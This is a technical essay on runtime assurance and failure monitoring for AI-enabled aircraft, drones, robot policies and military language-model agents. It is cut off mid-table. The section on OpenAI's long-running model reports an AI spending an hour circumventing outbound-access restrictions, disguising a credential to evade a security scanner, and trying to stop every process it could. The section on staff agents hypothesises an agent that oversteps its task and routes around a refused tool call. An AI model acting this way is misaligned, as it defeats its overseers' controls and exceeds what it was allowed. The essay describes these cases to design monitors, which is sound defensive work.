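The requirements were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. To meet the first two requirements, the system must not activate during refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. In the developers' research, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

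To put a number on "unnecessary", the developers used a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. They decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. If an aircraft descending at 100 metres a second must switch to the backup by a height of 500 metres, the system can act between 650 and 500 metres.

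In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself.

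Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and claims the system can prevent 98% of deaths from this kind of crash. Both organisations are describing their own product, but the saves happened in service, when pilots were in danger, which is stronger evidence than simulation. The US Navy plans to install the system on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

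The problem also suits the method unusually well because the terrain hardly changes, the software has a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### Taxiing with a badly trained network

An aircraft on a runway also has a simple backup, which is to stop. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration under Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and a controller steered by that estimate. The safety rule was to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway.

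Checking the rule required a second estimate of position, and the team built three:

- a GPS monitor, which added up measured velocity and was usually the preferred source;
- a computer-vision monitor, which found the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection and took over when GPS was missing or less accurate;
- an inertial monitor, which added up measured acceleration and served when both of the others failed.

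The software used the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop if it braked. It then issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and its result helped determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing.

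To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, while another learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, the distances from the centreline or the number of unnecessary stops, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

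The three position monitors were also less independent than they appeared. The vision monitor's estimate reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate of the other two. If the vision monitor misidentified a tyre mark as the centreline, the error could spread to the other two.

Cofer raises the wider question of whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. On a runway they can, because a painted line and a satellite position are available without the network. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes a later project in which Boeing, working with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, tested a machine-learning taxi system on a Cessna Caravan to work out what regulators should require of such systems.

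### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight-control software. DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI software had flown it in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The programme, Air Combat Evolution, had made 21 test flights since December 2022 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

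The design resembles Simplex, with the AI software as the complex controller. The X-62A has automatic safety trips that disconnect experimental software when the aircraft reaches preset limits. Safety pilots on board could also disable the AI and fly the aircraft themselves. DARPA said the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

A human backup has limited value at such speeds. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles an hour, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot might need most of that time to notice a problem and react, so either the pilot has to act on much earlier signs or software has to enforce the separation.

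The result is good evidence that the AI could fly close to another aircraft without a pilot taking over. It is weaker evidence that the protections work, because the backup was not needed and so was not tested. The taxiing team learned more about its monitors by testing them on a network that was certain to perform badly. The dogfights also did not test target identification, the hardest decision in an attack, because everyone knew which aircraft was the opponent.

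### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the first version of its F3269 standard on runtime assurance in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its authors had civil unmanned aircraft in mind, so it contains no rules for choosing targets. But a weapon builder could use most of its engineering requirements, including these:

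| Requirement | On the drone |
|---|---|
| Use the system only where both a monitor and a recovery function work | If the monitor works up to 30 m/s but the backup only up to 20 m/s, the drone may fly no faster than 20 m/s |
| Set a trigger threshold inside the hard limit | The backup takes over 60 metres before the boundary |
| Measure every delay, from sensor input to completed recovery | The 60 metres include image processing, switching and braking |
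| Check incoming data for valid values and consistency | The software rejects a position that jumps 300 metres in one second |
| Keep exactly one source of commands at all times | The network and the backup never steer together |
| Detect and handle failures of the safety components | If the monitor stops responding, the drone lands |

The trigger threshold and the hard limit create three regions. The complex controller flies the drone inside the threshold, and a recovery function flies it between the threshold and the hard limit. If the drone passes the hard limit, runtime assurance has failed.

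The standard also recommends, but does not require, that the designer specify an acceptable false alarm rate, prevent chattering and "not use [runtime assurance] as a substitute for poor complex function design". A drone could therefore meet every mandatory requirement and still interrupt its mission too often.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that the safety components need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If a steering failure could kill people, the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the strictest level, even if the neural network meets none. They also describe a German cargo drone whose monitor enforces a geofence, a boundary stored in software. If the drone crosses it, the system ends the flight to keep the drone away from populated areas. The monitor doesn't have to examine the complex controller, because limits on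 area, altitude, speed and flight time apply to the whole aircraft.

### Outcomes without a rule, and sensors that are wrong

A monitor of this kind can report only the failures that someone has written a rule for. The drone could circle a hospital for 20 minutes and terrify people below while staying within every limit. The programme could add a rule about hospitals after the first complaint, but that rule wouldn't cover a drone circling a school.

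Each new rule can also conflict with the existing ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. One design handles the more urgent danger first, so the aircraft may cross the geofence while it climbs. Another design calculates a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For a weapon near a national border, the people running the programme have to decide which rule takes priority before the flight.

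Statistical detectors can catch some problems that no rule covers, and a builder can use one to trigger the backup. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) does something similar with the landing system's own estimates of uncertainty. If a detector triggers the backup, the safety argument depends on how often the detector misses a problem.

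Even a well-chosen rule fails if the monitor has wrong information. If an F-16's navigation system wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore included checks that block the recovery manoeuvre when a supporting system has failed. These checks prevent a harmful manoeuvre but leave the pilot without protection, possibly when a crash is imminent.

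Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea on 6 January 2026. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had described a fault in the mission computer and could not see his flight path or determine his altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan asked the United States to speed up its installation. But a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) cautioned against blaming the crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS takes data from the mission computer, he said, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

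A shared computer creates the same weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the backup, the guarantee no longer holds. A builder can put the monitor on a separate processor with its own power supply and, if possible, its own sensors.

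An opponent can cause such faults on purpose, for example by transmitting false satellite signals that shift the drone's measured position by one metre a second. A check for sudden jumps will not detect this gradual drift. After ten minutes the drone is 600 metres from the position its monitor calculates, and it can cross a real boundary while the calculated margin stays positive. Comparing the position with landmarks in the camera image could reveal the error, but the fog that made the drone depend on satellites may also obscure the image.

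### Target identity

The hardest case for runtime assurance is a drone that mislabels a tractor as a missile launcher, because the monitor has no independent record of what each vehicle on a road is. The F-16's monitor, by contrast, gets the height of the ground from a map.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex design to perception instead of control. It favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors, because copies of the same software can share the same faults. A simple program with a laser rangefinder could confirm that a solid object is in front of the drone, which is enough to avoid a collision, but it couldn't confirm that the object is a launcher. A backup that could do that would need to solve the same recognition problem as the network, and would be about as hard to verify.

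The closest equivalent to pulling up is to hold fire. This command is simple and usually safe while the weapon is still on the drone, but a munition already in flight may have no safe way to stop. A weapon that always holds fire is useless, so the system needs a reliable condition for switching to this backup. It lacks one because the monitor has no correct label to compare with the network's.

Defenders of the method can reply that a monitor can reduce harm without recognising every target. It can still enforce the limits on time and area that the US directive requires, however the network classifies the tractor. A drone that searches an area without villages for 20 minutes will encounter fewer civilians than one that spends an afternoon over a town.

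Limits on target class are weaker if they rely on the network's own labels. The rule "attack only launchers" does not protect a tractor that the network has labelled "launcher". An independent measurement helps because the monitor can calculate a vehicle's length from the drone's altitude and the vehicle's size in the image, then reject anything shorter than nine metres. This would protect a four-metre tractor, but not a twelve-metre bus that the network had also labelled "launcher".

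The remaining harm also depends on the number of drones. Suppose that, even with these limits, a drone examines 50 civilian vehicles per flight and wrongly attacks one in every 1,000. If it carries one weapon, it can make at most one wrongful attack per flight and will average one every 20 flights. A fleet of 40 such drones, each flying once a day, would make about two wrongful attacks a day without any drone leaving its area or exceeding its time limit.

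## Watching learned policies and language-model agents

Some failures appear only in the sequence of a system's actions. A drone might fly towards a road, turn back after ten seconds, and repeat this until its battery runs low, while every camera image shows familiar farmland and every movement stays within its limits.

This problem matters most for systems that learn how to act as well as how to recognise objects. A learned policy is a neural network that converts camera images and other measurements directly into movements. Much recent research concerns robot arms run by vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also take a written instruction such as "put the cube in the bowl". *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLAs succeed at 80% to 90% of familiar tasks at best, but only 30% to 60% of unfamiliar ones. The robots in these experiments handle bowls, blocks and towels,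 so any lessons for military drones are extrapolated from civilian work.

### Plans that disagree

Many of these policies plan several steps ahead, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Suppose the drone's policy plans five seconds of flight, flies the first second and makes a new plan. The old and new plans both cover the next four seconds. If successive plans keep putting the drone in different places at the same moment, something is probably wrong.

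Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, turn this disagreement into a score. For m points that both plans cover, in one direction of movement, it is

d = (1/m) Σ |old_i − new_i| / v

where v is the distance the new plan covers over those points, with a fixed minimum for a robot that is nearly still. If the plans differ by 4 metres on average and the drone is about to cover 20 metres, d is 0.2. If it is about to cover only 4 metres, d is 1, because the same disagreement matters more in a slow, precise manoeuvre.

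A policy may also change its plan for a good reason, such as avoiding another aircraft. The method therefore keeps a running score of 90% of the previous score plus 10% of the new d. A single d of 1 raises the running score from 0 to 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65. At one plan a second, that takes ten seconds, in which the drone flies 200 metres.

An earlier method, STAC, samples many plans at every step and compares the whole set with the set from the previous step. Suppose the drone can safely pass a tree on either side, and half the sampled plans go left and half go right. A measure of how widely the plans vary would show high uncertainty, but STAC's score stays low if the previous set was also split evenly.

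In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested STAC with 256 sampled plans per step, and each step took 1.45 seconds on a workstation graphics card. The drone would fly 29 metres in that time. Fewer samples would make the method faster but the comparison less reliable.

Comparing plans can't reveal a policy that is consistently wrong. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction.

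### Lack of progress

A drone that keeps circling the same field gets a low disagreement score if its plans stay steady. To catch it, the monitor needs a measure of progress towards the goal. For a road search, the rule might be that the unsearched stretch must shrink by at least 100 metres every two minutes. A strong headwind could cause a false alarm, and a drone searching the wrong road would pass.

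Some tasks have no such simple measure. Seligmann and colleagues describe Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model that answers questions about video of the robot. Such a model can in principle detect that the cup is still on the table without a special rule about cups.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared a video-questioning monitor with their own detector, which reads the policy's internal features. The video monitor took 2.3 seconds per step, and the detector took a thousandth of a second. The detector also had a higher balanced accuracy, 0.84 against 0.71. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector flags and the share of successes that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

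The comparison put the video monitor at a disadvantage, because a single frame judged a failure was enough to classify the whole run as one. A larger model, or a rule that required several such frames, might have done better. The delay would still rule out checking every movement, but a drone could wait a few seconds for an assessment of its overall progress.

### Learning from successful runs only

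Xu and colleagues designed a detector called FAIL-Detect for builders who have recordings of successful runs but none of failures. It works in two stages. The first computes a score from the robot's observations, its planned actions, or both. The team compared nine scores, and the most consistent, called logpZO, uses a second network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise with a normal distribution. If the network converts a new observation into the vector z, the score is

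s = ‖z‖²

Familiar observations produce vectors of ordinary length, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce longer vectors.

The second stage sets a threshold that changes during the run:

η_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful calibration runs at time t, and h_t is a margin. A robot's score might always rise when it grips an object, so a fixed threshold high enough for that moment would be too high for the rest of the task. The builder chooses the margin so that a new successful run has at most a probability α of ever crossing the threshold. If α is 0.05 and 40 drones each fly once a day, this allows an average of two false alarms a day.

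This works only if successful runs go through the same stages at about the same times. Towel folding may, but a patrol that lasts 10 minutes one day and 40 the next does not. Seligmann and colleagues used a constant threshold for this reason.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They also changed the conditions, for instance by raising the camera 10 centimetres during a run or swapping in a green towel that the policy had never handled. The average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages use whichever score did best in each case, so they don't describe the accuracy of any single detector. One score, logpZO, ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the robot.

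In the tests on the real robot, most scores performed worse when the team calibrated the threshold in normal conditions and then changed them. Some scores flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these runs deserved an alarm because the robot was slow or jerky, even though it finished. For the drone, the unit would have to decide beforehand whether a slow search counts as a failure.

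### Reading the policy's internal features

SAFE uses failed runs as well as successful ones. Gu and colleagues found that a VLA's internal values moved into the same region when the robot was failing, even on different tasks. They therefore trained one small network on several tasks and tested it on others. In its simpler version, the network g converts the internal features e at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the results:

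s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The function σ maps any number into that range. Because the total can only rise, a long successful run also builds up a high score, so the threshold has to rise with time.

On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the simpler version of SAFE scored an average AUROC of 78, and a version with memory scored 77. The best older method, which measured distances between features, scored 74. STAC did better than SAFE on one of the four simulated set-ups, scoring 85 while the two SAFE versions scored 80 and 84. Gu and colleagues also ran a real robot arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and the simpler version of SAFE did best in that test. SAFE added less than a millisecond to each step.

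Thirty failed flights by an armed drone could be much more expensive or dangerous than a robot dropping a cup 30 times, so a builder would probably have to collect many of the failures in simulation.

Training on failed runs also raises the question of when the failure began. Suppose a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl. If the builder labels every step of the run "failure", the detector learns to treat a correct grip as a sign of failure. Park and colleagues avoid this, without anyone having to mark the moment of failure, by training on the detector's highest score in each run. The highest score in a failed run has to exceed the highest in a successful one, and scores after the sharpest rise have to exceed those before it.

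Their detector reached balanced accuracies of 0.91 and 0.97 on two sets of unfamiliar tasks with a real robot arm, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for the simpler version of SAFE. The US Air Force and Navy research offices helped fund the work, but the tasks were civilian. The results also average over lenient thresholds, which allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. At those rates, the fleet of 40 would produce six to ten false alarms a day.

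A detector that handles new tasks may still fail in new conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), which DARPA partly funded, tested SAFE with clutter, unfamiliar objects and different lighting. It then expanded the training and calibration data with runs that had extra objects and reworded instructions. The table gives F1 scores on a real robot arm. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect detector would score 1.

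| Detector | First policy (π0) | Second policy (π0-FAST) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The extra runs improved detection for both policies. But for the first policy, sounding the alarm on every run scored higher than either detector. F1 doesn't count successful runs correctly left alone, and more than half of the runs failed, so the score overstates how useful constant alarms would be to an operator. The figures are also averages over nine thresholds, some of them poor choices. Even so, a score of 0.54 is too low to justify relying on the detector in changed conditions. The method also covers only the changes the builder thought to include.

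A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one that used only the smaller set of real runs. This may help builders who can't risk many real failures.

Combining methods doesn't always help either. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if the plans disagree or if the internal features are far from the training data, measured by Mahalanobis distance. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks with two policies, and it was usually among the best three methods. Feature distance caught robots that repeated an action endlessly, while disagreement caught jerky movements. But on a kitchen task with one of the policies, disagreement alone scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall, and the combination scored 0.74. Feature distance alone scored only 0.62 and probably added false alarms. Builders should therefore test each method separately before combining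 them.

### Several machines acting together

A group of drones can behave in ways that no single drone's monitor would report. Suppose 11 drones fly in a line, and each follower copies the speed changes of the drone ahead but overcorrects by 20%. If the leader slows by 1 m/s, the first follower slows by 1.2 m/s and the tenth by 1.2^10, or about 6.2 m/s. If the drones were cruising at 20 m/s, every one stays well within its speed limit. Each drone's log shows ordinary braking, but the gaps between drones may become dangerously small.

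Recognition errors can spread in a similar way. Suppose one drone labels a tractor "launcher" and asks two others to check. They run the same neural network, so they make the same mistake and confirm the label. The group now has three reports of a launcher, and the planning software sends more drones. UNIDIR's researchers warned about this kind of feedback loop.

A group monitor needs measurements that no single drone can supply:

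| Measure | What the monitor compares | What it can reveal | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | The gaps between drones, and the size of speed changes along the line | Braking that grows from one drone to the next | The formation spreads out to pass an obstacle |
| Task allocation | The number of drones on each vehicle, and the road sections with none | Two drones follow one truck while nobody watches the road | A commander assigned both drones on purpose |
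| Message rate | Messages per second, compared with normal flights by a group of the same size | Drones keep repeating one another's alerts | Jamming blocks messages and hides the surge |

Message rates can rise quickly. If one drone in a fleet of 40 sends an alert to the other 39, and each of them passes it on to every other drone, the network carries 40 × 39 = 1,560 messages. Each drone has sent only 39, which may be well below its own limit.

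The builder also has to decide where the group monitor runs. A central computer can compare all the drones, but it loses data when an enemy jams the radio links. A monitor on each drone keeps working but covers only the neighbours within range, so it could detect a shrinking gap between drones, but probably not an unwatched road ten kilometres away.

There is little evidence from real formations that these measures work. The collision-avoidance result for groups of F-16s used modelled aircraft. The Patriot shooting in 2003 shows that real military systems can interact badly, but it doesn't show that a monitor would help. Calibration on real flights is also expensive, because the whole group must fly each of the 99 normal flights needed for a 1% false-alarm rate, which makes 3,960 individual flights for a fleet of 40. The calibration may not apply once the enemy has shot down ten of the drones,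 because a group of 30 has different normal spacing and message rates.

### Language-model agents on a military staff

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action, carries out that action with a software tool, and feeds the result back to the model. The tools might search a database, run code or send a message. The agent produces a sequence of actions, which a monitor can check in place of a flight path.

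The Pentagon plans to use AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, through tools it announced in June 2026 as part of its Agent Network project. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on plans for "an interoperable network of AI agents that gives commanders faster access to better information". Stanley said human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, although revised targeting doctrine also envisages systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. The announcement doesn't provide evidence of how well anyone can monitor these agents.

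Suppose a staff officer asks an agent to list bridges that need a reconnaissance flight. The agent searches a database of bridges, opens a folder of enemy vehicle sightings, ranks the bridges by traffic and files the top three in the strike-planning queue. Its account has permission for all four actions, so checking each one separately raises no alert, even though the agent has proposed strike targets when the officer asked only for places to photograph.

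A monitor for this agent could use the following records:

| Record | What the monitor compares it with | Warning sign in the bridge task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, with their inputs, results and times | The tools that the task requires | The agent writes to the strike queue, although the task needs only searches and a list |
| Permissions used | The permissions needed for this task, not all those the account holds | The agent opens the sightings folder with access left over from last week's job |
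| Refused calls and what follows them | Refusals in normal work | The system refuses access to the queue, and the agent reaches it through another tool |
| Deviation from the assigned task | The officer's instruction and any later changes | A reconnaissance list becomes a target list |

Ordinary software can check the first three records against fixed rules. Detecting deviation from the task usually requires judgement, either from a person or a second language model that reads the whole log. If the second model is a copy of the agent's, it may misread the instruction in the same way. The log also has to be stored where the agent doesn't have permission to change it.

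Statistical detectors are harder to apply to a staff agent than to the drone. The drone's patrols resemble one another, so 999 normal frames are some evidence of what the next one will look like. A staff agent may plan fuel deliveries in the morning and summarise intelligence in the afternoon, so an unusual sequence of tool calls may only mean that the officer gave it an unusual job. Comparing the agent's actions with the permissions and tools for its current task avoids this problem, provided that someone lists them when assigning the task.

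The agent's conclusion can sometimes also be checked against an independent source. Targeting experts in the Bloomberg report suggested automatic comparison with public maps to flag anomalies for human review. In the bridge task, a map might show that one of the three bridges leads only to a hospital.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The best-documented example of harmful sequences of actions comes from a civilian company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did unwanted things that the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

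In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met these restrictions. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner.

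To catch either case, a check on single actions would have had to recognise one step as forbidden. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. For example, if an agent responds to a routine connection failure by spending an hour trying to reach the same website by other routes, that is a reason to stop it.

OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company also found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and trained the new model to retain them. A staff agent that works for a day could lose a restriction in the same way, so its monitor should compare late actions with the original instruction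 as well as the latest message.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that every miss was of low severity. OpenAI judged the severity itself and gives no counts or false-alarm rate. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay. In one of the misses rated low-severity, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. On a military network, the same command might shut down a mission-planning service.

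In the disguised-credential case, the model wrote that it was trying to get around the scanner. Even so, monitoring cannot rely on a model's written reasoning alone.

### Wargames with language models

An agent that only advises can also contribute to harm through a series of recommendations. It might suggest moving ships closer on Monday, jamming a radar on Tuesday and striking it on Wednesday. Each suggestion is a small step from the last, and a commander may approve all three without having intended an attack at the start of the week.

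Wargames let researchers study this without real forces. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind with models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models are now several generations old, so the results can't supply an escalation rate for an agent that a military fields today.

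A wargame's design also affects what a monitor builder can learn from it. If players choose from a fixed list of actions, researchers can assign each one an escalation level in advance, such as 1 for a protest, 4 for a blockade and 8 for a missile strike, and track the level from turn to turn. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) concerns games without such a list. These games are closer to staff work, but someone has to interpret each move before scoring it, and two judges may disagree about whether "secure the strait" means patrols or an attack.

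Researchers have to run the same crisis many times to find out whether escalation is predictable. Suppose 19 runs end at level 2 and one ends at level 8, with a missile strike. The average is 2.3, which looks harmless even though one run ended in a strike. The spread of results matters more than the average. The path of each run does too, because a monitor could have time to respond to a steady climb but not to a jump from 2 to 8 in one turn.

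Measuring rare events takes many more runs than that. If a model orders no strike in 20 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a strike. Even then, the result applies only to that model, scenario and wording of the instructions. The rate could be different for a new version of the model, or if an officer described the same crisis differently.

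## Testing whether a detector works

To test a detector, a team creates the problem that the detector should catch, then counts how often and how soon an alert follows. For the hypothetical drone, the problem might be snow that makes the network's labels unreliable. The test has five steps:

1. State the event to detect. Here it could be "in snow, the network mislabels a vehicle for ten frames in a row", with an alert due before the tenth frame, when the planner acts. The team writes this down before seeing any results, because it determines what counts as a miss.
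2. Collect normal and abnormal cases. The normal flights should include ordinary but awkward scenes, such as low sun on a wet road. Each abnormal case needs a record of when the problem began, or nobody can measure the detection delay.
3. Fix the threshold on separate data. If a team tries 20 thresholds on the test flights and reports the best one, part of the result is luck.
4. Run the full system. The detector may be slower on the drone's computer than on a desktop, the radio link may hold up the alert, and the planner may ignore it.
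5. Count misses, false alarms and detection delay, and relate them to mission hours.

Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers and a dataset that the developers never used for training. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave related advice in its slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024). It expected teams to choose the wrong metrics and the wrong split between training and test data at first, and told them to save data for later. A team that changes its metrics after seeing the results needs fresh data for the next test.

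Suppose the team flies for 50 hours and stages 60 problems. The detector flags 54 of them in time, flags four too late and never flags the other two. It also raises 35 false alarms. Late alerts count as misses, so the miss rate is 6 in 60, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is 0.7 an hour.

The misses are harder to convert into an hourly rate because the team chose how many problems to stage. If a real patrol meets such a problem once every 200 hours, a 10% miss rate means one miss every 2,000 hours. The average delay leaves out the two problems that never caused an alert, so a detector that responds only to easy cases can look fast.

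### What AUROC and FPR95 hide

Researchers seldom answer these questions directly in published comparisons. According to *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), AUROC became a standard metric because it doesn't require researchers to choose a threshold. Most papers also report performance at one fixed threshold.

AUROC compares every abnormal score with every normal one. If three normal frames score 1, 2 and 4, and two abnormal frames score 3 and 5, the abnormal frame scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. This figure summarises performance across every possible threshold, including many that no unit would use.

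The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm at a single threshold, set so that the detector catches 95% of abnormal cases. Some researchers define the metric the other way round. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through, so it measures misses rather than false alarms.

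Two invented detectors show how much these choices matter. All their scores follow normal distributions. Both give normal frames scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For abnormal frames, detector A's scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, while detector B's have mean 1.9 and standard deviation 1.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 91% | 91% |
| False alarms when the detector catches 95% of abnormal frames | 61% | 40% |
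| Misses when the detector accepts 95% of normal frames | 25% | 40% |
| Abnormal frames caught when 1 normal frame in 1,000 raises an alarm | 48% | 12% |

AUROC doesn't distinguish the two detectors. Detector B scores better on the first version of FPR95, but at ten frames a second, a 40% false-alarm rate means four false alarms every second. At a limit of 36 false alarms an hour (last row), detector A catches four times as many abnormal frames as detector B. Someone choosing a threshold needs to know how many abnormal frames a detector catches at the number of false alarms their own operators can handle.

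None of these figures includes detection delay. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, reports delay alongside AUROC and FPR95. For simple anomalies, the same few detectors did best on all three measures. For harder ones, the best detector could depend on the measure, so a builder has to decide which measure matters most before choosing a detector. The benchmark also compares normal and disturbed runs at the same point in time, because otherwise a score that rises towards the end of every run could look like successful detection.

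### When hazards are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose 1 engagement in 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 95% of hazardous engagements with a 5% false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%

Of 100,000 engagements, 100 are hazardous, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, so the operator gets about 53 false alarms for every correct one.

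In a test with equal numbers of hazardous and safe engagements, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real, but only because hazards are 500 times as common in that test as in the field. Improving its detection rate hardly helps in the field, since catching all 100 hazards would raise the share of real alarms only to 2.0%. Making half of the alarms real would require a false-alarm rate just under 0.1%.

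The detector still provides information, because an alarm raises the chance of a hazard from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 54, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1 in 19,000. Whether that justifies the interruptions depends on how much harm misses and false alarms cause. The calculation also requires an estimate of how rare hazards are, which a staged test can't provide. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, only 0.19% of alarms are real.

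### What 300 trials without a miss can show

The 95% detection rate has to come from tests on hazardous cases, and small tests leave a wide margin of error. Suppose a team stages 300 independent hazards and the detector catches them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, so a detector that misses about 1% of hazards would pass the test without a miss one time in 20. At 95% confidence, the test rules out miss rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

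The upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a miss. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. One miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. After thirty normal flight hours without a false alarm, the upper limit on the rate is still about 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours.

The trials must be independent. If 300 snowy frames come from ten flights, and frames within a flight are nearly identical, the test is closer to ten independent trials than to 300. Even with no misses in ten trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. If a hazard occurs in 1 in 1,000 engagements, collecting 300 real ones would take about 300,000 engagements, so the team has to stage them. The result then applies only to hazards like the staged ones.

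### The 2026 vision-based landing study

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, April 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a single task, using a small neural network that draws a box around the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

| Monitor | What it checks | How the study built it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Whether conditions fall inside the specified operating envelope | Rules for the aircraft's position and tilt, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and at most 10 degrees of roll |
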